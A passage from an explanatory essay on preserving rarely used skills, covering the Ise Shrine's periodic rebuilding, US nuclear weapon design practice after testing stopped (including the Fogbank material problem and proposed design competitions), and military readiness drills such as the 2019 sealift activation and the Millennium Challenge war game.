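The restorers first had to raise money. A Buddhist nun, Seijun of the Keikoin convent, collected donations from powerful families for the 1563 rebuilding. The museum historian Fukada (2025) writes in *式年遷宮はつづく* that the warlord Saito Dosan granted a pass in 1556 so that the logs could float down the Kiso river. His son's army killed him twenty days later, but the timber still reached the coast the next year. For the 1585 rebuilding of both shrines, priests' agents asked the warlord Oda Nobunaga for 1,000 strings of cash. According to the Ise city library's account, *三英傑と遷宮*, he gave 3,000 so that ordinary people would not have to contribute, and told his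 officials to release more from a store of 16,000 if the shrine needed it. He died that summer, before the rebuilding was finished, and his successor Toyotomi Hideyoshi paid for the rest.

The restorers had no living teacher for the carpentry, but they had at least four other sources of help. One was a record of the 1462 rebuilding compiled by Fujinami Ujitsune, a priest of the Inner Shrine. Yoshikawa told the symposium that probably every priest at Ise would name Ujitsune as the most important priest in its history. The restorers could presumably consult his record, though it is unclear how much a carpenter could learn from it. The treasures were easier to remake because craftsmen could take dimensions more accurately from the previous set than from any description. Each set was kept for twenty years, and envoys from the capital had always inspected it and had craftsmen make copies.

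The building is also simple. It has the form of an ancient storehouse and is made of plain cypress, reeds and metal fittings, so carpenters who worked on other wooden buildings would have had most of the skills already. Some building work may have continued at the shrine throughout the gap. A Shinto scholar at the symposium argued that the priests kept holding their yearly rites in those years and could not have let the halls collapse. In earlier centuries they had sometimes moved the deity into a temporary hall outside the normal schedule. If they did so during the gap, a few carpenters would have had some practice.

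The 1585 rebuilding of the Inner Shrine had another advantage, because the Outer Shrine had been rebuilt only 22 years earlier and about half of that crew could still have been working.

It's hard to establish how far the restored buildings differed from the old ones. Okada, a Shinto scholar, noted that earlier remains may lie beneath the white pebbles, where archaeologists are not allowed to dig. Okada also accepted that the form slips a little over long periods, and said that people had repeatedly tried to restore it. The article *Japan's Ise Shrine and Its Thirteen-Hundred-Year-Old Reconstruction Tradition* (1998) treats the latest rebuilding as evidence of ancient building methods, on the grounds that each rebuilding closely follows the one before. That inference requires an unbroken series of rebuildings, but the series was interrupted for a century. The form can drift even without an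 interruption, because carpenters who copy the last hall also copy its mistakes.

The rebuilding has certainly changed in some ways. Before 1585 the two shrines moved their deities in different years, as in 690 and 692 and in 1190 and 1192. In 2013 the two transfers were three days apart. The older timing could have given a carpenter who worked at both shrines two rounds of practice in each cycle. An organisation with several similar things to rebuild would do well to stagger them for that reason. The number of treasures has also grown over time. After the revival, the Tokugawa shoguns, who paid for the rebuildings, ordered the shrine to keep to the old methods and try nothing new.

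So Ise supports a modest version of the uninvention argument. The rebuilding resumed after everyone who had done it was dead, but nobody can be sure that it was done the same way. The carpenters also had an easier task than weapon designers would, because they were restoring a simple building while carpentry in general was flourishing.

### Timber, vines and feathers

Rebuilding also needs materials, which can be harder to renew than skills. The halls require very large cypress trunks. At first these came from the shrine's own hills, but suitable trees grew scarce from about the eleventh century, and by 1304 the Inner Shrine's mountain had none left. Fukada attributes the shortage partly to local people, who also cut trees on the hills for building timber and for firewood to serve the crowds of pilgrims.

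The search for timber then moved from forest to forest. In 1339 an armed force took control of the river that carried the logs. The court debated whether to postpone the rebuilding, consulted diviners and chose a mountain in another province, with a good port downstream. It used timber from there only once. Since 1709 the timber has come mainly from the Kiso mountains in central Japan, and in January 2025 the emperor approved Kiso again.

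Around 1900, aides to the Meiji emperor suggested saving timber by setting the pillars on foundation stones with concrete, so that the halls might last two hundred years and the forests could recover. The emperor refused because he wanted the buildings to show how the ancestors had built. If he had agreed, the timber problem would have eased, but with two centuries between rebuildings, no carpenter could have learned from someone who had worked on the previous one.

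The government reserved forests for the shrine until 1947, when the arrangement ended after the separation of religion and state. In 1923 the shrine began its own two-hundred-year planting programme. Its hills supplied timber in 2013 for the first time in about seven centuries. According to MLIT, they provided a quarter of the timber, and Visit Mie says the trees need another hundred years before they can supply enough. The reeds need planning too, because they take about eight years to reach the required length of over two metres.

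The treasures depend on crafts such as weaving, dyeing, lacquer work and metalwork, most of them long concentrated in Kyoto. After the Second World War the makers of one type of vine box disappeared, very quickly by the symposium's account. They had lost their customers in the years between rebuildings, and one order every twenty years evidently did not keep them in business. The crested ibis, whose feathers decorate one of the treasures, died out in Japan as farmers began to use pesticides. The Shinto scholar thought it close to a miracle that so many other crafts had survived.

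### The carpenters of 2033

The carpenters face the same danger. Between rebuildings they live on other traditional work, much of it for shrines and temples. The Independent reports that the number of Shinto shrines has fallen sharply in recent decades as the population shrinks and young people leave the countryside. This should leave fewer repair jobs on which apprentices can learn.

There is little evidence of a shortage at Ise itself. An undated article in an online encyclopedia, Samurai Archives' *Ise Shrine*, mentions growing concern that the particular skills of the Ise carpenters may be dying out. But the shrine found its workers in 2013, and it has resident studios. Kawai's story is mixed evidence. It is encouraging that a thatcher could join and do the work well, but the project would hardly have needed to recruit through a chance remark if it had trained apprentices waiting.

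The main carpentry for the current rebuilding should begin around 2029, so the organisers have about three years to find and train people. If ordinary work on traditional buildings keeps shrinking, the shrine will have to employ more carpenters between rebuildings or spend the start of each one teaching recruits basic carpentry.

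## How much of the real work an exercise must include: nuclear designs that are never produced

Each rebuilding at Ise ends with a finished hall that other carpenters can judge. American nuclear weapons designers have had no such finished result to judge since the United States stopped test explosions in 1992. Since then they have practised parts of the job, mainly calculating, checking each other's calculations and refurbishing old warheads. Designers and the officials who oversee them still disagree about whether practising the parts keeps the whole skill alive.

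An end-to-end exercise runs from the first step of the real work to a finished and tested result. It gives better evidence of skill than a partial exercise, but it costs more, and when the result is a nuclear weapon it may also alarm other governments. The dispute in the United States has mostly been about how much of the work an exercise can include before those drawbacks outweigh the training.

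### What stopped in 1992

In June 1992 the federal government cancelled all orders for new nuclear weapons, so designers no longer had a reason to design them. In September Congress ordered a moratorium on nuclear testing, and designers could no longer find out whether a design worked. The anthropologist McNamara, writing about Los Alamos, describes test racks rusting above the Nevada desert.

During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the nuclear part of American weapons, held more than 50 formal design competitions and conducted over 1,000 nuclear tests, according to *Physicists Present Divergent Views on Need for Nuclear Weapon Design Competitions* (Ambrose, 2016). That averages more than one competition a year after Livermore opened in 1952, and more than twenty tests a year for the country. A newcomer could make a prediction, see it fail, ask an older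 colleague why, and try again on the next test.

The laboratories first tried to preserve their staff's knowledge by recording it. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that scientists were filling vaults in New Mexico and California with details of how American bombs work, in an archive they called the Knowledge Preservation Project. Staff at Los Alamos feared that without it, in ten or twenty years the country would be unable to maintain its weapons or start making them again. The archive could not record their tacit knowledge.

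Gusterson (2005), another anthropologist of the laboratories, argues that training also became longer and more formal, and that the knowledge designers acquired became more carefully codified. He attributes this partly to the loss of testing and partly to the laboratories' growing older and larger, so some of the change would probably have happened even if testing had continued.

### Reviews in place of tests

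In 1995 President Clinton announced the Stockpile Stewardship Program to keep existing weapons reliable without exploding any. It paid for new experimental machines and very powerful computers. Twenty years later, a National Academies committee of fourteen experts assessed how well the laboratories were checking and practising their work, in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). (The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, oversees the laboratories.) The committee thought the new facilities had improved designers' understanding of weapons and attracted good scientists. But designers who used them were not practising all the skills needed to design and engineer a weapon.

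The other substitute was peer review. Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science a year. About half involved only the laboratory's own staff.

In the most thorough review, a multi-year project that began in 1996, two separate teams re-examined the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. Each team studied the warhead's design, test history and inspection records to decide which parts needed changing. The laboratories then replaced this method with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. Under an arrangement that began in 2008, each director receives an assessment of his laboratory's weapons from a team at the other laboratory, which uses its own computer models. The assessment goes only to the director who asked for it, and no funding depends on it. Some current and former directors told the committee that the arrangement works because neither laboratory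 wins or loses.

These reviews find mistakes. Staff at Sandia, a third laboratory, which designs the non-nuclear parts, made a mathematical error in a safety system. In-house reviewers missed it, but a British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems caught it. Reviews are also a form of practice. The committee suspected that their greatest benefit comes before the reviewers arrive, when designers rerun their calculations and notice that something looks wrong.

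The committee looked for cases in which peer review had missed a problem and found no clear ones. This offers limited reassurance, because without tests a mistake that the reviewers missed could stay hidden for decades. Having two laboratories is a good safeguard only while their models remain different. Some observers worried that the models were converging, since staff were moving between the laboratories and officials were encouraging the laboratories to share computer programs.

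Nuclear tests were also an imperfect check. The committee noted that they would have exposed few, if any, of the problems that reviewers found, because a test showed only roughly whether a weapon worked and seldom showed why. Designers who have only reviews may therefore become better than their predecessors at explaining old weapons, but that is a different skill from designing new ones.

Production work continued through life-extension programmes, in which the laboratories and factories replace a warhead's ageing parts. These gave Sandia's engineers plenty of practice, because they had to design replacements for old electronics that could no longer be bought, and they could test the results. The designers at Los Alamos and Livermore got much less practice, because the nuclear part was largely a rebuild of the original with a few changes of material.

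### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The laboratories came closest to a real competition in the mid-2000s. The government wanted to replace some of its Cold War warheads with a design that would be easier to make and maintain, and that it could approve without a nuclear test. One team came from Livermore and Sandia's branch in California, the other from Los Alamos and Sandia's main site in New Mexico.

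The National Academies committee called both of the study's designs innovative and said that the work had motivated the staff. As part of the review, each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting that included officials from the defence department and the NNSA. The criticism led to substantive improvements in both designs, but it also left deep resentment between the laboratories and a mistrust of the NNSA that the committee still found in 2015.

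The same laboratories criticise each other's work in the directors' assessments without this bitterness, probably because the audience is different. In the replacement study, designers first heard their rivals' objections in front of the people who would choose the winner, before they could fix anything. The committee recommended that in future the NNSA state the requirements and selection criteria in writing before work begins, and that rival teams criticise each other privately before presenting their designs to outsiders. That would keep most of the useful feedback, although the losing team might still resent the result.

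The NNSA chose Livermore's design in 2007, but Congress cancelled the programme before anyone had finished the engineering or built a prototype. As a result, neither team found out whether its design was practical, and the choice between them rested on the judges' opinion. The committee said designers must "close the loop", meaning that they should at least find out in practice whether anyone could manufacture their designs. Senior staff at both laboratories agreed that paper studies alone were not enough to maintain their skills. Two later studies, one of a cruise missile warhead and the other of warheads that the Navy and Air Force could share, also went no further than computer simulation.

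The replacement warhead was not meant as an exercise. The teams believed they were competing to design a weapon the country would deploy, which presumably explains much of their enthusiasm and their bitterness. Because the weapon was meant for deployment, their practice also depended on whether Congress wanted it. A competition to design a weapon nobody intends to deploy would be easier to protect from that sort of cancellation, but it might be harder to get people to care about winning.

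### A prototype that stays out of the stockpile

In 2015 the National Academies committee judged that peer review at the laboratories was healthy but design competition was unhealthy. Its main concern was that nobody was practising the whole sequence, from the concept for a new device to an engineering prototype good enough that the military could in principle adopt it. Staff with hands-on experience of designing or testing weapons were retiring, and the committee expected their number to reach zero "in the next decade or so".

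It proposed a series of competitions, perhaps one every five years. Each would occupy a few dozen laboratory staff, with more in the first year, and would also involve the factories and one of the armed services. The teams would design a device from scratch, but it would have to be close enough to known designs for experts to agree that they could certify it without a nuclear test. They would engineer the device, build it and test it without a nuclear explosion. One such test sets off the conventional explosives around a harmless stand-in for the nuclear material, to see whether the device compresses it properly. The prototype would never enter the stockpile.

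The table compares how far the different kinds of work go. Of these, only the Cold War programmes also included nuclear tests.

| Kind of work | New nuclear design | Complete prototype | Flight test | Production in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War weapon that entered service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Life-extension programme | Mostly not | Yes, of an old design | Yes | Yes |
| Replacement warhead study | Yes | No | No | No |
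| Competition proposed in 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A five-year interval suits a career better than Ise's twenty years, but it would give far less practice than Cold War designers had. A recruit would work on two competitions in the ten years or so that full training takes. In the same time, a designer in the 1970s would have seen ten or more competitions and a couple of hundred tests, though without taking part in all of them.

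The start date of the competitions mattered more than the interval between them. If the first had begun in 2016 and the second in 2021, veterans of nuclear testing could have taught at both. The committee's forecast implies that almost none would have been left by a third competition in 2026. Each year of delay therefore lost teaching time that later competitions could not recover, however well the NNSA ran them.

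The committee expected the extra cost to be modest, since the staff would be using skills they should be exercising anyway under research programmes that cost about $548 million in 2015. This may be too optimistic, because a physicist who spends two years on a competition cannot spend that time on other research, and the committee did not estimate the cost of the prototype.

### "How do you make it real without it being real?"

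The committee's two chairs, the physicists Paul Peercy and Jill Dahlburg, defended the proposal before Congress in January 2016 (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition*, 2016). Dahlburg compared weapon design to cooking. A beginner with a recipe will probably fail, and a beginner with a video will do somewhat better, but to learn what the cook means by a pinch of salt you have to be in the kitchen. This repeats the argument about tacit knowledge, which the chairs used to explain why designers had to build something.

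Peercy also argued that designers need feedback from building and testing devices. The two laboratories' computer models sometimes give different answers, he said, and a test shows which is right. The kind of prototype he proposed would show whether the factories could make the device and whether the conventional explosives worked as predicted, but it would not resolve differences between the models about the nuclear explosion itself. Peercy told the members that "the bottom line" was that you don't know whether your design will work when you don't understand the physics, a standard his own proposal also fails to meet.

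Jim Cooper, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said the committee wanted a realistic competition but also wanted to stop before building a warhead. He asked, "How do you make it real without it being real?"

Peercy replied that the committee had discussed including flight tests but decided against them because they would cost too much, might send the wrong signal to an adversary, and were the defence department's business, while the committee's task concerned the NNSA. These are respectable reasons, but none of them concerns what designers need to practise. Most exercises are probably limited by such considerations, and this does no great harm if the organisers keep a list of the steps they have left out and don't treat success in the exercise as evidence that people can do those steps too.

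Cooper also complained that nobody had considered what the State Department would think. The committee had acknowledged that critics might see the competitions as preparation for making new weapons quickly, which could spur an arms race. It answered that the product would be a "nuclear device" and not a warhead. This would probably not reassure a foreign government, which would care more about the skills the Americans had gained than about the name of the product. The committee also wanted adversaries to have confidence in the American workforce, but it is hard to convince a rival that you could build a new weapon whenever you liked while also convincing it that your practice shouldn't concern it.

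Two physicists who could not attend sent written objections. Roy Schwitters accepted that skills need exercise, using the phrase "use it or lose it", but called the proposal "so vague and poorly supported that it cannot be analyzed in a serious way". In *Comments on Peer Review and Design Competition* (Schwitters, 2016), he asks how anyone would set the problem and choose a winner, what would happen to the results, and whether good people would still find the competitions attractive after a few rounds.

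This is a little harsh, given that the committee had specified the interval, the rough number of staff and the main features of the prototype. But his question about the winner is a good one, because without a nuclear test a panel would have to judge which of the two designs would have worked better. Schwitters also asked why the committee had limited the competitions to design, when other essential capabilities might be going without practice too. The manufacture of a material called Fogbank turned out to be a good example.

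Richard Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. By Ambrose's account, he agreed that competitions could refresh designers' skills and had earlier recognised such benefits in the replacement warhead study. But he thought the United States would rarely need a weapon with new capabilities just because another country had improved its own. He also pointed out that designers could exercise their skills on the laboratories' work against proliferation and nuclear terrorism.

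Working out what a foreign or improvised bomb might look like has the advantages of an unfamiliar problem and a customer who needs the answer. The work can also include building hardware, since Congress had already authorised the laboratories to build prototypes of foreign weapons to help intelligence agencies. But copying a foreign weapon gives American factories and the armed services little practice in working together on one of their own, and the analysts may never see the real weapon to check their work against it.

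Near the end of the hearing, Cooper asked whether laboratory directors couldn't simply test their staff by giving them design problems. Peercy answered that such a test only works for problems whose physics the examiner can work out. An examination can show that a designer has learned what the older designers know, but not how the designer would cope with a problem nobody has solved. Designers need judgement mainly for problems of that kind.

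The committee's unanimity does not settle the matter. Some prepublication reviewers did not fully support its conclusions, and their comments are confidential. The laboratories also stood to gain from the recommendation, since their staff would get the interesting work. In the following Congress, the House Armed Services Committee reprinted Garwin's letter in a hearing record, so the objections were still in circulation.

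### Designers who had forgotten how to argue with engineers

Practice on separate parts of the job may also miss knowledge that belongs to no single specialist. Benjamin Sims, the Los Alamos sociologist who criticised the uninvention argument, studied the relations between designers and engineers after testing ended. Designers are responsible for making the nuclear part work, while engineers have to make it into an object that fits a missile, survives handling and can be manufactured. Each side needs concessions from the other, and during the Cold War they bargained over these on every new weapon.

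Sims found that after years without new weapons, designers and engineers had to relearn how to negotiate with each other. An engineer learns from experience which of a designer's demands are firm and which include a safety margin that the designer will trade away. If the two haven't worked on a shared product for a decade, neither knows how the other will react, and newcomers on both sides have never seen such a negotiation.

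Dahlburg described something similar to Congress, using the example of an instrument for a satellite. Its designer has to buy parts, work with a camera maker and understand the electronics, and so must know many people in the industry. The same is true of a weapons designer. She said one question a full exercise answers is "Do I know the telephone numbers?" In a simulation, designers never have to call the factory and learn that a part can't be made.

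Sims also found that inspecting ageing weapons created new skills. During the Cold War the military usually replaced a weapon before it grew very old. Since then, staff have had to learn how materials change over decades and which changes matter. The laboratories therefore gained knowledge after 1992 as well as losing it. People get better at the work they do, and after 1992 that work was mostly looking after old weapons. Managers could go wrong if they take obvious competence at maintenance as proof that the laboratories could also design a new weapon.

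### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76 warhead. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989, after which the plant closed the production facility. Around 2000 the NNSA decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

By then the agency no longer knew how to make it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that the plant had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The NNSA had recognised the danger early and planned for it, but did not carry out the plan properly. It spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late.

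An account that Los Alamos published the same year explains part of the difficulty. The new workers followed the historical process as closely as they could, but the quality of the product was unreliable. Eventually they found that one of the raw materials had once contained an impurity that helped the process work, and that modern cleaning removed it. The original workers had succeeded partly by luck and had no reason to investigate. They did not know that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded it or told a successor.

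This goes beyond tacit knowledge. Dahlburg's cook knows how to season the dish, even if she can't explain it. At Oak Ridge, the workers' skill, the raw materials and the equipment had together produced a good result, but nobody knew everything it depended on. Only making the material again, with the suppliers and equipment available by then, could show that something was missing.

Only a few years earlier, two teams had thoroughly re-examined the W76, and they may well have understood its design better than anyone had for years. But knowing exactly what a component must do doesn't mean you can make it, and no design review could have given the factory that ability.

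A competition every five years might have caught the problem if the teams had needed Fogbank for their prototypes. Making even a small batch in the 1990s would have shown that the process was in trouble, while more of the old workers were around to help. But a team free to choose its materials will sensibly avoid one that is difficult to make, and the replacement warhead was partly an attempt to move away from such materials. A blank-slate exercise therefore tends to leave out the most fragile skills, so the organisers may have to require an awkward old component that no competitor would choose.

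Still, the factory recovered the process at a cost that was small for a weapons programme, so the loss was what Dennis calls a "show slower".

### The Stockpile Responsiveness Program

Before the hearing, Congress had created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program through section 3112 of the defence act for 2016, which became law in November 2015. The program is meant to keep in constant practice every capability the country needs to take a nuclear weapon from first concept to deployment.

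The law requires the programme to pass knowledge and direct experience from one generation of designers and engineers to the next, shorten the time needed to reach a prototype, and exercise the coordination between the NNSA and the defence department. The programme is also supposed to demonstrate from time to time what the laboratories can do, for example by building prototypes, flying them and planning how to certify a weapon without a nuclear test.

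On paper, the programme addresses several criticisms of the 2015 proposal. Its objectives cover manufacture as well as design, which addresses one of Schwitters's concerns, and they bring in the defence department, whose absence had limited the committee's version. Peercy told the House subcommittee that the programme was "very well-aligned" with his committee's recommendations and went further by including flight tests. The programme did not address Cooper's worry about foreign reactions, which more realistic exercises can only increase.

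In June 2025 the programme carried out a flight test. Unlike a simulation, a flight test gives clear evidence of whether equipment survives launch, heat and vibration, and it makes the laboratories meet a deadline and work with the people who run the test range. But a flight test of new equipment doesn't test a new nuclear design, and teams can do it well without having taken any nuclear design from concept to prototype.

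The law requires the programme to exercise everything, but in its early years Congress gave it only tens of millions of dollars a year, out of a weapons budget of more than ten billion. That amount can more easily fund separate demonstrations than two complete teams and two prototypes. As far as is publicly known, nobody has held the full competition that the National Academies proposed, in which rival teams would each take a new nuclear design through to a finished device. The programme has apparently practised many of the steps without joining them, which was the committee's main complaint about the work before 2015.

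### What real warheads exercise, and what they don't

The laboratories now have new warheads to develop, which changes the need for practice designs. Livermore is responsible for the W87-1, for a new land-based missile, and Los Alamos for the W93, for submarines. Because these warheads are meant to be produced, designers have to satisfy a military customer, argue with engineers and find out whether the factories can make what they ask for. The W87-1 also requires newly made plutonium cores, which the United States had produced only in small numbers since its main factory stopped in 1989. This work gives the factories more practice than an exercise of a few dozen people could.

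Some skills will still get little use. Officials intend to certify both warheads without nuclear tests, so designers have to stay close to designs that earlier generations tested. This constraint is sensible, and the 2015 proposal had a similar one, but it will give designers little practice in going beyond the old designs. The laboratories are also developing separate warheads, so they are no longer competing to solve the same problem, as they did during the Cold War. Each can review the other's work, but the reviewers will not have had to solve the problem themselves.

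Real programmes are also slow. Studies of the W93 began in the early 2020s, and officials have planned for the first finished warheads in the mid-2030s. A designer with a thirty-year career would complete about two such projects. Many would join halfway through one and leave halfway through the next, so they would never see their own early decisions cause trouble in the factory ten years later. Short competitions could fill that gap, because a team that finishes a prototype in three or four years still remembers why it made each choice.

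Small competitions would also be useful insurance. If Congress cancels a warhead halfway, as it did with the replacement warhead, the staff lose the part of the work in which they would have found out whether they were right. The best time to run a competition would be alongside the real programmes, while designers, engineers and factory staff are already working together, but managers are least willing to spare people for practice then. Once the programmes end, managers will have plenty of people to spare but no real warhead work for them to do.

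## Testing whether a whole organisation can still do the job: military readiness drills

The weapons laboratories could decide for themselves which parts of the job to practise. Armed forces don't know what they will have to do first in a war, so they also hold readiness drills, which test a unit on its wartime task. A drill can look much like training from outside, but in training an instructor may stop the exercise, explain a mistake and let people try again, because the purpose is to improve them. In a drill, the order comes at short notice, and the unit passes or fails with the people and equipment it has that day.

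### Thirty-three ships in five days

The US government keeps several dozen cargo ships in port, most of them old, to carry tanks, ammunition and supplies overseas at the start of a war. A skeleton crew of about ten looks after each one. When a ship is called up, unions and the company that manages it have to find the rest of the crew among civilian mariners, who otherwise work on commercial ships. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the government called up more than forty of these ships, many of which had hardly left the pier in years. Only about a quarter were ready on time.

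In 1994 the military began unannounced drills of reserve ships, called Turbo Activation. According to DVIDS, the Defense Department's news service, a ship must have a full crew, habitable quarters and working cargo gear within five days of the order. A sea trial usually follows. Most of the drills involve a few ships at a time, but in September 2019 the military called up 33 of the 61 ships in the reserve fleet at once. That March, the heads of the two agencies most responsible for the fleet, the Transportation Command and the Maritime Administration, had warned Congress about the fleet's condition. gCaptain's *Turbo Activation Ready Set Sealift* traces the large drills to their testimony.

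Twenty-seven of the 33 ships were ready for sea within five days, just above the target of 80 percent, according to The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019). Only one never sailed. The drill went fairly well by that measure, but the result was much worse when the Transportation Command combined this figure with two others. gCaptain's *Turbo Activation 19-Plus* calls the combined result perhaps the most damning finding.

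| Measure | Share | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for tasking, out of the whole fleet | 63.9 percent | 39 of 61 |
| Ready for sea within five days, out of those activated | 81.8 percent | 27 of 33 |
| Successful on the mission itself | 77.8 percent | Probably 21 of 27 |
| All three multiplied together | 40.7 percent | About 25 of 61 |

The goal was to have 85 percent of the fleet available, or about 52 ships.

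The 40.7 percent is an estimate that assumes the ships left in port would have done as well as the ones that sailed. It also counts partial successes as failures. For example, none of the large roll-on/roll-off ships passed its speed run. One of them, the Benavidez, had overheating engine cooling water and could reach only 16.4 knots. Ships of this type are built for about 24, so on a 4,000-mile Atlantic crossing the Benavidez would still have delivered its tanks, but in ten days instead of seven. On the other hand, a drill that ends with a sea trial does not test how ships would handle an ocean crossing, an enemy, or the months of sailing that would follow.

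Calling so many ships at once made the 2019 drill much more informative than the usual small ones. If only 60 percent of the ships could be ready in time, a drill with four ships chosen at random would still produce a perfect score about one time in eight. Small drills also can't show whether there are enough mariners for all the ships, since the same engineer can sail in March and again in June. The choice of ships has also been uneven. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* found that some had been activated several times and others rarely or never, and called the condition of those not recently activated a major unknown.

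Between drills, commanders rely on reports about the ships, which the Defense Department's Inspector General found unreliable. The two agencies that ran the ships used different criteria for availability. In April 2018 one ship developed a fault that would have made it unavailable under the Navy's rules, but the Maritime Administration went on reporting it as available for 99 days. The Navy's sealift command accepted such reports without checking them. Over three years the department spent $477.8 million maintaining 35 of these ships without verifying that they would be ready when needed.

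### Crews for the second voyage

The merchant mariners who crew the reserve ships keep in practice through their ordinary jobs, much as the carpenters of Ise do by working on other traditional buildings. This works only while those jobs use the same skills. Many of the reserve ships run on steam, which has almost disappeared from commercial shipping, so steam engineers have few places to practise or keep their certificates current. Mark Buzby, the Maritime Administrator, said in Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019) that the organisers had found enough steam engineers that year, but with difficulty, and that he expected it to get harder.

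The drill also did not test whether relief crews were available. Mariners want to go home after four to six months at sea and must then be replaced. The Maritime Administration estimates that a full mobilization lasting longer than that would leave the country about 1,800 mariners short, according to MarineLink, and the agency said the shortage may have grown since the pandemic. Ann Phillips, who succeeded Buzby, was unsure even of the first crews for the reserve ships, telling a House subcommittee that she was "not confident that all of those ships would be manned", as The Maritime Executive's *U.S. May Not Have Enough Mariners Available to Mobilize Sealift Fleet* reported.

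The fleet has since shrunk. The overview *Merchant Marine* counts 48 surge ships, down from 61 in 2021. gCaptain reports that the government has signed ten-year contracts worth $6.2 billion for the upkeep, crewing and activation of 51 reserve vessels. A smaller fleet needs fewer crews, which helps a little. The Navy is also reducing the number of support ships it has to crew. It plans to sideline some by the end of 2026 and move their crews elsewhere, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy to sideline support ships, re-assign mariner crews amid worsening workforce shortages*.

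The current Maritime Administrator, Stephen Carmel, told Congress in April 2026 that only about 80 privately owned American-flag ships still trade internationally (*Statement of Captain Stephen M. Carmel*). He said shipyards cannot keep skilled workers on occasional orders, because skill needs continuous work. He was arguing for a policy that would guarantee cargo to American ships, and he states the principle too absolutely. The carpenters of Ise keep their skills on occasional orders, but they have other work in between, which American shipyards and steam engineers lack.

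In February 2026 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was still citing the 2019 results and said that a repeat on that scale was "long overdue". But a repeat would draw on mariners, who are already in short supply. In June Carmel told Congress that his agency was looking for ways to reduce the stress that activations put on them. Ships also depend on trains to deliver their cargo on time, and Carmel pointed out that nobody had examined the whole transport system for many years in the way that Nifty Nugget did in 1978. That exercise simulated moving an army to a war in Europe and found that the services' transport plans did not fit together.

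### Forgetting and turnover

A battalion or a warship's company is supposed to be a practised team, but a reserve ship's crew are mostly strangers when they come aboard. Even a practised team can lose its skill as people forget or leave, and armies seldom measure either effect properly. An American brigade trains for a few weeks at a large centre such as Fort Irwin in California, usually after a year or more of preparation, but nobody brings the same brigade back every three months to measure how fast its skills decline. The best evidence on group skill comes from laboratories and factories.

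In the 1990s the psychologists Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote taught people to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups of three and others individually. A week later everyone worked in a group. The groups that had trained together remembered more and made fewer mistakes, apparently because their members had learned who was good at what. In a follow-up, people who trained in one group and were then moved to another did no better than people who had trained alone. They had forgotten no more than the others, but what they had learned about their old teammates no longer helped.

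Breaking up a team isn't always harmful. Jamie Gorman and Nancy Cooke (2011) trained teams of three to operate a simulated drone and brought them back after a break of about three to thirteen weeks, some with their old partners and some with new ones. The longer break hurt performance. Reshuffling had some benefits that helped offset the disruption, probably because the new teams could not rely on habit and had to talk to each other. But everyone in the experiment had already learned the job, which is usually not true of a unit's replacements.

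The fullest attempt to measure forgetting in a working organisation is based on the American shipyards that built hundreds of nearly identical Liberty ships during the Second World War. Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) estimated that a yard lost about a quarter of what it had learned every month, which would leave 3 percent after a year. They couldn't explain the loss by worker turnover. Peter Thompson later reanalysed the programme with better data, allowing for changes in what the yards were building, and estimated a loss of roughly 4 to 6 percent a month, which would leave about half after a year. Because two careful studies produced such different estimates, applying either figure to a battalion would be unwise.

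Turnover is easier to calculate. If a fraction q of a unit leaves each year, the share of those who took part in a drill and are still there after t years is (1 − q)^t. With q = 0.3, a plausible figure for a military unit:

| Years since the drill | Participants still in the unit | Five-person crews with nobody missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 percent | 17 percent |
| 2 | 49 percent | 3 percent |
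| 3 | 34 percent | Under 1 percent |

The second column is the first raised to the fifth power, which assumes that people leave independently. After one year, most people remain, but five crews in six have lost at least one member. A unit must repeat the drill every 23 months if half its members are to have taken part in the last one, but to have crews that are unchanged since the last drill, it must drill far more often or stop moving people.

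The formula also assumes that long-serving members are no more likely to leave than newcomers, but many armed forces post people for fixed terms. If everyone served three years and four months, 30 percent would still leave each year, yet only 10 percent of the original unit would remain after three years, rather than the 34 percent given by the formula.

Forgetting reduces readiness further. Suppose that 80 percent of those who stay can still do their part after a year without practice. Then 56 percent of the posts (0.7 × 0.8) are held by someone who took part and still remembers how to do the job. A refresher can raise that to 70 percent at most. The other 30 percent are held by newcomers, who need the full training unless they learned the job in another unit. A commander who responds to a bad result by ordering a refresher for everyone may therefore be addressing forgetting when turnover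 is the larger problem.

Replacements with experience elsewhere can also be a hazard. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Several of those on watch were on temporary assignment from a cruiser with different steering controls, and nobody had trained them properly on the McCain's. The crew became confused about which console was steering and believed they had lost control of the ship.

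### The war game that started again

A drill gives good evidence only if the organisers allow the force being tested to fail. The most famous dispute about this concerns Millennium Challenge, a war game that the US Joint Forces Command ran over three weeks in the summer of 2002. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people, combining computer simulation with live troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, an unnamed enemy in the Persian Gulf, against the American side, Blue.

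Van Riper, who commanded Red, sent his orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue could not intercept them. When Blue's fleet came close, he attacked first with many missiles and small boats, sinking sixteen ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers restored the ships and continued the exercise. According to Van Riper, they later told him to switch on his radars where Blue could destroy them, and forbade him to fire at the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He gave up his command, and newspapers soon reported his complaint that the game was rigged.

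Military leaders denied it. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a side killed on the first day could either sit idle for the next thirteen or be revived for thirteen more days of experiment. The live troops were also available only on fixed dates, so their landing had to go ahead whatever had happened to the simulated fleet. But the command acknowledged in its own final report that the controllers had restricted Red until the ending was scripted, which had ensured a Blue victory.

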